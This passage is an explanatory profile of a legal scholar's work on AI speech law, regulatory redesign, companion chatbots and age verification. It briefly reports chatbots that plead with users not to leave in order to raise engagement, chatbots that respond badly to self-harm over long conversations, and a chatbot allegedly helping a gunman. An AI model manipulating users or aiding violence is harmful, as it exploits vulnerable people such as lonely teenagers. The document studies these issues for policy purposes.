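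TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, takes almost the opposite position to Salib's. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) argues that most current proposals restrict speech because of its content. Courts would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. He expects bans on AI companions for children and broad bans on expert advice from chatbots to fail this test. A law prohibiting chatbots from discussing edible mushrooms would have the same problem.

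Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, agrees with Barthold that the First Amendment protects many AI outputs, but would still allow defamation claims against companies over harmful falsehoods. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* proposes instead that protection depend on a meaningful human contribution to what the machine expresses. This would treat a novelist using AI differently from someone who tells a system to attack a group of politicians and leaves it to write and post thousands of messages.

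Kaminski and Jones's argument does not depend on any one of these theories being correct. Their advice to stop treating free speech as the only question is useful to a legislator, who can choose which kind of law to write, but less so to a judge, who must rule on the defence a company has raised.

### What the courts have done

American courts have so far avoided a general ruling on whether AI output is speech. The best-known case followed the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old who had exchanged intimate messages with a Character.AI companion chatbot for months. His family sued, and the company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, as *The Listener’s First Amendment* recounts, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was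 speech, and she let most of the case continue. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce a final ruling.

The radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation suit against OpenAI in a Georgia court in the same month as Conway's ruling. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that Walters was accused of embezzlement, but had not believed it. The court found that OpenAI's warnings would have alerted a reasonable reader to possible errors, and that Walters had failed to prove fault or damages. Because the court examined OpenAI's conduct, it did not need to decide what ChatGPT intended.

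Companies continue to raise free speech defences. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that OpenAI did so after ChatGPT allegedly helped a gunman who attacked a university, and says the law still has no concrete precedent. Conway's decision therefore supports Salib less than it may appear to. She declined to call the output speech based on the arguments before her, and another judge could decide differently.

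### Can a free speech defence defeat the other approaches?

The four areas of law that Kaminski and Jones compare do not carry equal weight in an American court. Because the Constitution overrides ordinary legislation, a company can use the First Amendment to challenge a content moderation law, a risk regulation or an FTC order. The company can still win even if Kaminski and Jones are right that lack of intent is no problem in those three areas.

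Kaminski has acknowledged how powerful this defence can be. According to the Yale Law Journal's *Margot E. Kaminski* page, *From Gods to Google*, a 2025 article she co-wrote without Jones, calls the First Amendment "a well-known barrier to sensible technology regulation" and argues that religious speech cases have given companies powerful tools against regulation. In their joint essay, Jones and Kaminski present the First Amendment as one way the law can construct AI, and the essay's practical value in the United States depends on how much room judges leave for the others.

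Even risk regulation is vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that required online businesses to report on the risk of children seeing harmful material and to plan how to reduce it. The court thought the rule probably forced companies to express opinions about speech. A requirement to test whether a chatbot can recognise poisonous mushrooms should be easier to defend, since it concerns factual accuracy and physical safety.

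In 2026 the FTC published a draft policy statement about companies that may be manipulating their AI systems in ways that defeat consumers' expectations of objectivity and accuracy. TechFreedom (2026) objected that the agency had not explained how it could use its powers against deception this way under the First Amendment. The FTC has long policed commercial speech, such as advertisements, which has less constitutional protection than most other speech. But a chatbot's answer about history or politics is usually not an advertisement, even if a customer pays for it.

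The objection is strongest where the truth is in dispute. TechFreedom accepts that the FTC has policed the accuracy of public health claims, but contrasts these with opinions on contested questions of science or history. The FTC could check an advertisement's claim that a chatbot can tell which mushrooms are safe.

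## Her current work on regulators, technical investigations and families

Since 2024 Jones has spent much of her time on how agencies can find out what a company's software does and make the company change it. Laws about cookies or chatbots achieve little unless agencies can do both. Besides teaching her course with Ohm, she has helped write proposals for rebuilding American regulators and campaigned for stronger laws on children's use of technology.

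### Agencies for an industrial economy

The Tech Institute runs a multi-year project to redesign the administrative state, the government agencies that write and enforce detailed rules under powers granted by a legislature. Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* lists harms that existing institutions have failed to counter, including misinformation, surveillance and data-driven bias, and concludes that only "a complete overhaul will do". In engineering, a "stack" is the layers that make up a software system.

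The project has published six concept papers, beginning with Georgetown Law's *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024), on how agencies could see what happens inside companies. *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use* deals with the software that agencies buy, and *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* covers public participation. The papers on policymaking, legitimacy and enforcement list the same four authors: Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen, Nina-Simone Edwards, Jones and Ohm. These four also call the earlier papers "our" reports and cite the one on monitoring as the work of Cohen "et al." The papers' ideas developed partly in workshops with academics and regulators, so no single proposal should be treated as Jones's own.

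In their account, Congress designed the agencies' basic procedures nearly a century ago for an industrial economy. To make a new rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect comments, respond to them and defend the result in court. Government auditors who studied 16 rules found that the process took about four years on average and nearly 14 in the slowest case. A social media company, by contrast, can change its product overnight. Wealthy companies can also slow an agency down by organising large numbers of comments or using their own comments to prepare a lawsuit. The final rule is often a broad command such as "avoid deceiving consumers", which leaves companies to decide how to turn it into software.

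The paper adds a new reason for the doubts about consent that Jones raised in her book on cookies. A company may need consent from only a small share of its users to train a system that affects everyone, so a clearer banner would not help the people who refused.

### Three tools and a companion chatbot

*Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) proposes several ways for agencies to act sooner and revise their rules more often. Companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, are a good test case for three of them.

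A policy sandbox would let an agency experiment with its own rules. Existing "regulatory sandboxes" usually relax the rules so that companies can experiment with products, whereas Cohen and colleagues would let the agency try out closer supervision, using settings it can adjust. The agency would publish its plan, invite comments and record what it was testing and how often it would review the results. For the chatbot, it might require a pause after 45 minutes of conversation with a minor. If teenagers came back when the pause ended, the agency could lengthen it or drop the idea without starting another four-year process. Congress would have to authorise the sandbox first, and the agency could not hand the experiment to a private vendor.

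Continuous adversarial testing means repeatedly trying to make a system fail. The chatbot's developer would have to notify the regulator before launching it, using it in a new way or changing it significantly. Government experts and approved outside researchers would then run standard tests and more open-ended ones. A tester might pose as a lonely fourteen-year-old for several weeks, because a chatbot that responds well to a first mention of self-harm may respond badly after hundreds of messages. The authors do not want a passed test to be treated as an endorsement. They would need to define a "significant" change carefully, though, since developers update their models often and a long notice period could delay a safety fix.

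Premarket licensing would keep the chatbot off the market until an agency approved it. The authors point to the American systems for approving drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors, and suggest that large language models might need their own type of licence. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) compares AI companions with drugs and medical devices. A licence could allow sales to adults while the company studied the effects on teenagers.

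Cohen and colleagues admit that licensing can be very slow, and they propose giving agencies enough money and technical staff to monitor systems as they run. Deciding which products need a licence may be harder. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and ordinary chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. Licensing only products sold as companions would therefore not cover a teenager who confides in a general-purpose chatbot, while licensing every chatbot would give an agency control over much of the AI industry.

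The Virginia report also finds that scientific evidence about minors and chatbots is limited. This favours the sandbox, which would produce some of the missing evidence. The sandbox is probably safer in court as well. According to the report, rules about the flow of data, such as page breaks or limits on forwarding messages, are more likely to withstand First Amendment challenges than rules about content. American courts are especially hostile to laws that require official permission before publishing, and a chatbot company would surely argue that a licence requirement is such a law.

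### Accountability beyond the courts

Agencies with these powers would themselves need supervision. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that Americans rely too heavily on courts to provide it. In the traditional model, an agency applies a general rule to a particular case and explains its decision, and anyone who disagrees can appeal. They think this works badly for a regulator that must act on probabilities before the evidence is complete, and for software that learns from data about whole populations and may offer no explanation that a judge could check.

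Suppose an agency uses software to decide claims for disability benefits, and the software gives too little weight to letters from psychiatrists. At present, each rejected claimant has to spot the problem and appeal. Cohen and colleagues propose a system that would group most appeals so that reviewers could see the pattern. Experts would also decide a sample of claims without seeing the software's answers. Once the agency found the fault, it would have to reprocess every affected claim, reverse the wrongful refusals and apologise. Claimants could talk to trained staff, who could flag a troubling case but not change the decision.

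The proposal goes further than Jones's earlier criticism of the human in the loop, since the authors tell policymakers to ignore much of the conventional wisdom on that subject. Their system would catch repeated mistakes much better than individual appeals do, but it offers less to a claimant whose case is so unusual that the mistake forms no pattern, who would still need an ordinary appeal. The authors accept that the Constitution requires some role for appeals.

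They also propose two new offices. A government information commission, an idea from the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka, would routinely publish information about what agencies do, so that people would not have to obtain it one request at a time. An independent Office of Government Integrity would monitor how agencies use their own computer systems and data, working with the inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each agency. The authors cite the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, as evidence that the prospect of a later investigation may not deter officials from misusing data.

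An office that could look into every agency's computers might itself become dangerous, so its staff would have no direct access to citizens' personal data and could read other agencies' systems but not alter them. Deliberately removing data would be a crime, and a permanent log would record everything the staff did. The office also could not block another agency's plans. Its main power would be to warn Congress, the White House and the public, and if Congress ignored a warning, the misuse could continue. This reliance on warnings fits poorly with the authors' own definition of oversight, which requires specified consequences because disclosure alone may change nothing.

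### Cost and legality

All of this would be expensive, and current law would not allow much of it. Cohen and colleagues write that they are "less concerned" with these objections at this stage, and that where the law conflicts with their proposals, "it is current law that needs to change".

That reply is fair for statutes. Congress wrote the procedures that agencies follow and can rewrite them, and a reform project that accepted every existing statute could propose very little. But Congress cannot remove a chatbot company's First Amendment defence by ordinary law, or settle on its own when a president may dismiss the head of a supposedly independent office. Faster rulemaking mostly needs votes in Congress, while a licence for chatbots would also have to be upheld by the Supreme Court.

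The question of cost is hard to put off because the project's papers call for at least six new bodies, including a board to monitor digital companies and a department of technology. The authors say that Congress already gives enforcement agencies too little money for their present work. With little funding, the plan could spread the same few experts across more offices.

Giving agencies faster powers and companies fewer chances to appeal also carries a political risk, because a hostile administration would inherit both. The authors recognize this danger. They describe the second Trump administration as having "essentially dismantled" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and they would require clear legislation before any agency could experiment. Legislation limits an agency's legal powers but cannot guarantee that the people running the agency will use them fairly.

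### Evidence for enforcement

The legitimacy paper referred readers to an enforcement report, *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, which came out eleven weeks later, on 22 July 2026. In it, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that technology companies treat penalties as a cost of doing business. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and its settlements tend to require privacy programs and audits but leave the product much as it was.

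Jones and her coauthors want all but the smallest companies to keep "diff maps", records of how a manager's instruction became code. Programmers call the differences between two versions of a file a "diff". If the managers of a companion chatbot ordered a ten percent increase in engagement, the map should show who turned that target into a chatbot that pleads with users not to leave. An agency could then order a redesign, much as safety regulators order the recall of a faulty car. The company would propose a repair, and the agency could reject it and eventually take the product off the market.

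Executives in designated industries, which could include AI chatbots, would be personally liable for violations even if they did not know about them. This proposal, the harshest in the paper, might encourage executives to produce defensive paperwork as well as safer products. Britain has made senior bankers formally responsible for parts of their firms since the 2008 financial crisis, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that British regulators have brought few cases against individuals and imposed low penalties.

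They also prefer several enforcers to one, so that a company does not escape enforcement when a single agency loses interest or money. Federal investigators would share their evidence with state attorneys general with authority over the same matter. In some cases, an agency would also have to publish its reasons for not bringing charges, to help states decide whether to bring their own.

### The Technology Impact Lab

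Jones and Ohm already work with state attorneys general through the Technology Impact Lab, a course they have taught together since spring 2024. Students from the law school, CCT and elsewhere in the university must apply to join, and the professors look for a mix of technical skill, policy knowledge and professional experience to form balanced teams.

Students attend weekly lectures on the history and practice of technology policy and investigate a question for an outside partner. One of their methods is to analyse network traffic. An investigator can run an app on a test phone, record what data it sends and to which companies, and compare the results with the app's privacy policy. According to Georgetown Law (2023), grants from the Ford Foundation and a university network run by the think tank New America paid for dedicated staff when the lab began. The staff included a manager, Jon Brescia,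 who had spent a decade investigating companies' privacy practices.

The original announcement listed nonprofits, research institutions and government agencies as possible partners. By October 2025, Jones's biography mentioned only state attorneys general. Georgetown Law's *Tech Impact Lab*, a recruitment poster for fall 2026, also advertises partnerships with government agencies. Each team produces a summary of its findings, a history of earlier work, an analysis of what the findings mean for the partner and the wider field, and recommendations for future research.

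For example, the Class of 2025 wrote its final paper on AI in Colorado's schools. It focused on software that drafts individualized education programs (IEPs), the plans that American public schools must write for pupils who qualify for special education. An IEP describes how a child is doing, sets goals for the year and lists the help the school will provide. According to Georgetown Law's *Technology Impact Lab*, the students found that AI could make schools more efficient and teaching more personal, but also carried risks. They recommended delaying sensitive tools until compliance was in place.

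IEPs are a good reason for caution. To get a useful draft, a teacher may have to enter a child's diagnosis, test results and behaviour into a company's software. If the draft sets the wrong goals and a busy teacher approves it, the child could spend a year getting unsuitable help. Jones had found the same weakness in other automated systems with a human in the loop. Delay also has a downside, because paperwork takes up time that teachers could spend with pupils.

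Student investigators can see what an app sends from a phone, but usually not what the company does with the data afterwards. An attorney general can demand internal documents, so the lab's findings are likely to be most useful at the start of an investigation, when officials are deciding what to ask for. Enforcement agencies keep most investigations confidential, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how often the students' work leads to a case.

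### An adults-only internet

Jones's work on families began with *Are We Tumbling Toward an Adults-Only Internet?* (2024), which considered the side effects of laws that American states were passing to protect children online. She wrote it with Mac Milin Kiran, then a master's student in CCT, and Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown. Florida had banned social media accounts for children under 14, Utah required parental consent for minors, and California wanted safer default settings. All three laws depended on websites being able to tell children from adults.

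The authors argued that a website able to do this could either admit only adults or build a system for parental consent, remove addictive features for younger users and moderate what they saw, risking a penalty for any mistake. Admitting only adults would be much simpler. If enough companies did so, children would lose access to much of the internet without any legislature having voted for that.

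Jones and colleagues raised the possibility "neither to warn nor celebrate". They thought the public should first decide whom the internet is for. People who wanted children off social media could let the laws take their course, while those who wanted children to keep their access would need to turn from age verification to digital literacy and pressing platforms for better controls.

Companies have since taken both approaches. Axios reported that Character.AI decided in October 2025 to stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. A month earlier, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025), OpenAI was developing a ChatGPT for teenagers and planned to use age checks to move them off the adult version. Both companies faced lawsuits over harm to young users, so their decisions don't clearly show the effects of age-verification laws. They suggest, however,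 that a large company can more easily afford a separate product for children.

### The case for age checks

By October 2025 Jones had come out in favour of strong age checks. In *American Style Age Verification*, Jones and Morell (2025) urge lawmakers to be sceptical of any child protection bill that does not require them. Clare Morell is a fellow at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank. Jones and Morell point out that American law has drawn a line at age 13 since 1998, but most platforms just ask users their age and accept the answer.

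Under their two-layer plan, a phone, computer or browser would check the user's age once, during set-up, with a selfie, an identity card or an existing digital ID. It would then send websites a signal that the user was an adult or a child, without a name or birth date. Social media platforms, pornography sites and AI companions would have to respond to the signal, and check the user's age themselves if no signal arrived or the user seemed to be the wrong age. Apple and Google supply 99 percent of mobile systems, by the authors' figures, so rules for a few companies would reach almost every phone.

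A fourteen-year-old opening a TikTok account would get a restricted version and, in some states, would need a parent's consent. Snapchat would turn away an eleven-year-old and notify the parent. For that, Snapchat would need more than the simple adult-or-child signal that the paper first describes, because it has to know whether a child is under 13.

The law had moved in their favour that summer. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify age, using a more lenient test than the strict scrutiny that had stopped earlier laws. The ruling does not settle whether age verification can be required for social media or chatbots, because minors have no constitutional right to pornography but do have a right to much of what they read and write elsewhere. Congress has also considered requiring app stores to verify ages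 and get a parent's permission before a minor downloads an app.

Other bills deal with chatbots directly. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would give parents more control over how their children use chatbots. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) considers the bill flawed but prefers parental controls to bans, because families and children differ. One contributor to *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, would start with the GUARD Act and a federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors. Jones and Morell's system could support either approach, since both depend on knowing who is a child.

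KGI's *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (2026) records critics' objections that age checks are easy to evade, invade privacy and shut out people entitled to enter. Jones and Morell answer the privacy objection best, because a site would learn very little about its visitors. They are less convincing on exclusion, because a new phone would treat anyone who gave no proof of age as a minor, including an adult without suitable documents. Public Knowledge's *Weighing in on the Age Verification Debate* suggests limiting any mandatory checks to features especially risky for children, which would lock out fewer adults.

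The plan also makes the outcome Jones described in 2024 more likely. If every phone sends a free and reliable age signal, a website can refuse all minors at almost no cost, and nothing in the proposal would stop it. That may be acceptable for a companion chatbot, but it would be a serious loss if news sites or discussion forums did the same.

Jones (2026), in *‘Teen Consent’ Is Not a Solution to Social Media*, an essay for *The New Atlantis*, rejects the idea that teenagers can solve the problem by agreeing to terms themselves, which she says suits only technology companies. Her plan with Morell gives the decision to parents, who would receive a notification and approve or refuse a download with one tap. Parents who get twenty of these notifications a week may start responding without reading them, as people often do with cookie banners.
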